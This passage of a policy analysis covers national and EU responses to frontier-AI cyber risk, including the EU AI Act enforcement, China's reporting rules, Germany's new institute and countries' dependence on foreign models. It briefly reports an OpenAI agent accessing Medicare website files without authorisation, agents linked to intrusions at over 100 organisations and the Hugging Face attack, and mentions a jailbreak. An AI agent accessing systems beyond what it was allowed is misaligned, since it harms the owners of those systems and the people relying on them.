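Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and lists cyberattacks among the risks that developers must always assess. Under the Code, a developer has five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The American Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and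 Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model or have the developer withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is enough to matter even to a leading developer, since a company with turnover of €40 billion would face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

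So far the Commission has mostly explained the rules, through the Code and guidelines on which models they cover. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement. Before August, EU officials had trouble even getting access to models. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported that there was no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI on cyber tests. Bloomberg had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos, but the agency would not comment.

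The new powers help only with models on the EU market. If Anthropic or the US government limits a model to American partners, the Act's duties for that model probably do not apply, although criminals could still steal it and attack European targets with it. Models that a developer uses only for its own research, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, are probably not covered either.

### More predictable, or only slower?

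The Fable 5 case in June illustrates how the two systems differ. If the Commission had already had its present powers and had learned of Amazon's jailbreak, it could have asked Anthropic for information, evaluated the model and required a fix. Anthropic would have known which law applied and how large a fine it risked, and could have challenged a decision in the EU's courts. It would have been very unlikely to receive a sudden, unexplained order like Lutnick's.

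The same procedure would probably have been too slow if a hostile group had been using the jailbreak. The Commission has been slow to enforce other technology laws. It opened a case against the social network X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. If a case about a frontier model took that long, the model would be several generations old by the end.

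The EU's rules are therefore more predictable for a developer preparing a release, but slower in an emergency. Although the criteria are public, "systemic risk" is a flexible standard, so some uncertainty remains.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may do more for cyber defence in the near term. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers of digital products to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* lists the deadlines: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty is the same whether a person or a model discovered the flaw, so the law doesn't depend on any forecast of AI progress. The American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, relies on voluntary reports. But the Act's main requirements for product security don't apply until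 December 2027.

### China's fast reports and open models

China has leading AI developers within its borders and can compel them to follow its rules. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessments mainly cover forbidden content, so they are a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network.

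Chinese officials recognise that AI poses cyber risks. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists automating attacks, finding security flaws and writing malicious code among the possible misuses of AI. The framework is guidance, so the binding rules on cyber risk come mainly from older kinds of security law. Under rules in force since 2021, manufacturers of network products must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and people who find a flaw may not give unpublished details to foreigners, except the product's manufacturer. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major incidents within an hour.

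When a model finds a flaw, China can therefore learn of it before most users have a patch. Early notice could help with repairs, but Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use such reports to prepare attacks. The NSA's double role creates a similar temptation to use flaws for attacks.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, shows how researchers close to Chinese policy think about frontier models. Academics at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the project, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The paper states that it does not represent any country's position. It defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a compute threshold, and places criminal misuse and risks to critical systems among the most pressing concerns. Where harm could be widespread and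 hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to roll a model back or shut it down.

No developer can do the last of these with an open-weight model. Several of China's best models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are open-weight, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is listed as a contributor. The report calls for better governance of open models, but a country that followed its advice strictly would have to keep some of its strongest models unpublished. The report also leaves out military uses, so it does not address how a state might use these models to attack others.

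### Countries that depend on foreign models

Other countries risk having their access to frontier AI cut off by another state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models. The June restrictions showed that the state where a model is produced can withdraw it in days, then restore it to some users before others. A government could use this power to bargain. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

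The closest historical parallel to countries seeking their own frontier models is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The risk of losing the signal was enough for Europe to decide to build its own system, Galileo, even though most European governments were American allies. The comparison helps explain why countries want their own frontier models, but it is weaker evidence that they could have them. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, and the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.

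Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries not to try. They propose several layers of protection instead, each of which has its own weakness:

| Layer | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Allies negotiate published criteria, advance notice and exemptions | The producing state can break its promise |
| Locally run models | Sensitive work continues in domestic data centres | The chips still come from abroad |
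| Open-weight backups | Nobody abroad can switch off a stored copy | They trail the best closed models |
| Regional pooling | Small countries share computers and specialists | The members have to agree on who gets priority |
| Basic security | It stops many attacks whatever tools the attacker has | It can't match frontier tools at finding new flaws |

The backups have to be on the country's own machines, because a hosting company could withdraw a model as suddenly as its developer could. In July, American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The country also needs the hardware to run the models it stores. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. Almost any government could afford that,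 but one set of chips would serve only a limited number of users. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Britain has money and expertise but still can't end its dependence on American AI models. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its leading AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain has no guarantee that American models will stay available, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only diplomacy can supply one.

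The June cut-off may have been an aberration. Washington lifted the controls within weeks, and American developers have a strong reason to resist another cut-off because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the controls took effect before commercial pressure could stop them, so a hospital that relies on a foreign model to monitor its network should at least test its backup in advance.

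### Germany builds an institute, Australia finds an intruder

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI security institute. The decision followed a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against German banks (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The government was worried about the model but did not at first have access to it (Newswav, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*).

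Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute has begun with staff and skills from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency covers other dangers from AI models. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the institute will evaluate models and advise the government but will not regulate anyone. Interest groups want it clearly separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it with unreleased models.

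That separation is awkward at present. The Federal Network Agency announced that it became Germany's main enforcer of the AI Act on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A developer might hesitate to show a weakness to one part of an organisation when another part can investigate the developer. The conflict is limited because the Commission, rather than a national agency, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a company owned by the federal government, which would also let it pay more than ordinary public salaries when competing with AI companies for the same few specialists.

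Wählisch notes that the German government has not settled what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk. AISI has the same problem because it can tell a developer about a danger but can't make the developer fix it. Germany could pass the finding to the European Commission, which has that power, but a country outside the EU has no such option.

Australia learned about its exposure to AI cyber risks from a breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September. According to LBC, the government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of wider compromise. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’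 to be breached, warns AI minister*, so Australia was not the only country affected.

Disclosure was useful, and Narayan cited the breach about three weeks later when he announced Britain's measures. But disclosure gave Australia no control over the cause. Australian law can make operators of critical infrastructure report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, but that duty falls on the victim. Australia's hacking offences also fit the case poorly, because they generally require a person to have intended the unauthorised access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

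### What no country can manage alone

An incident like Australia's involves at least two countries, and usually only the developer has the records needed to explain it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If those agents had entered a foreign ministry's network instead, the ministry might have spent that week treating the intrusion as an attack by a hostile state.

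The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing's statement called it an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help by letting one government tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, provided its own companies have noticed and reported it. As announced, the dialogue does not limit what either country may build or publish.

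Wider agreement looks distant. Business Standard reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for a single set of global principles and standards, and that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Sharing information is easier than agreeing on rules, but Britain's October proposals would restrict international sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes partners. Governments have good reasons not to send details of unfixed flaws to everyone, but hospitals in countries outside this group, such as Brazil and Kenya, may run the same software as hospitals in Britain.

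Few countries are ready to exchange incident reports. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without such arrangements has little to pass on when something goes wrong at home, and may have no office to receive a warning from abroad. Any government could close part of this gap alone by requiring the developers it hosts to notify foreign victims directly. The United States could do the most, because most of the leading developers are there.
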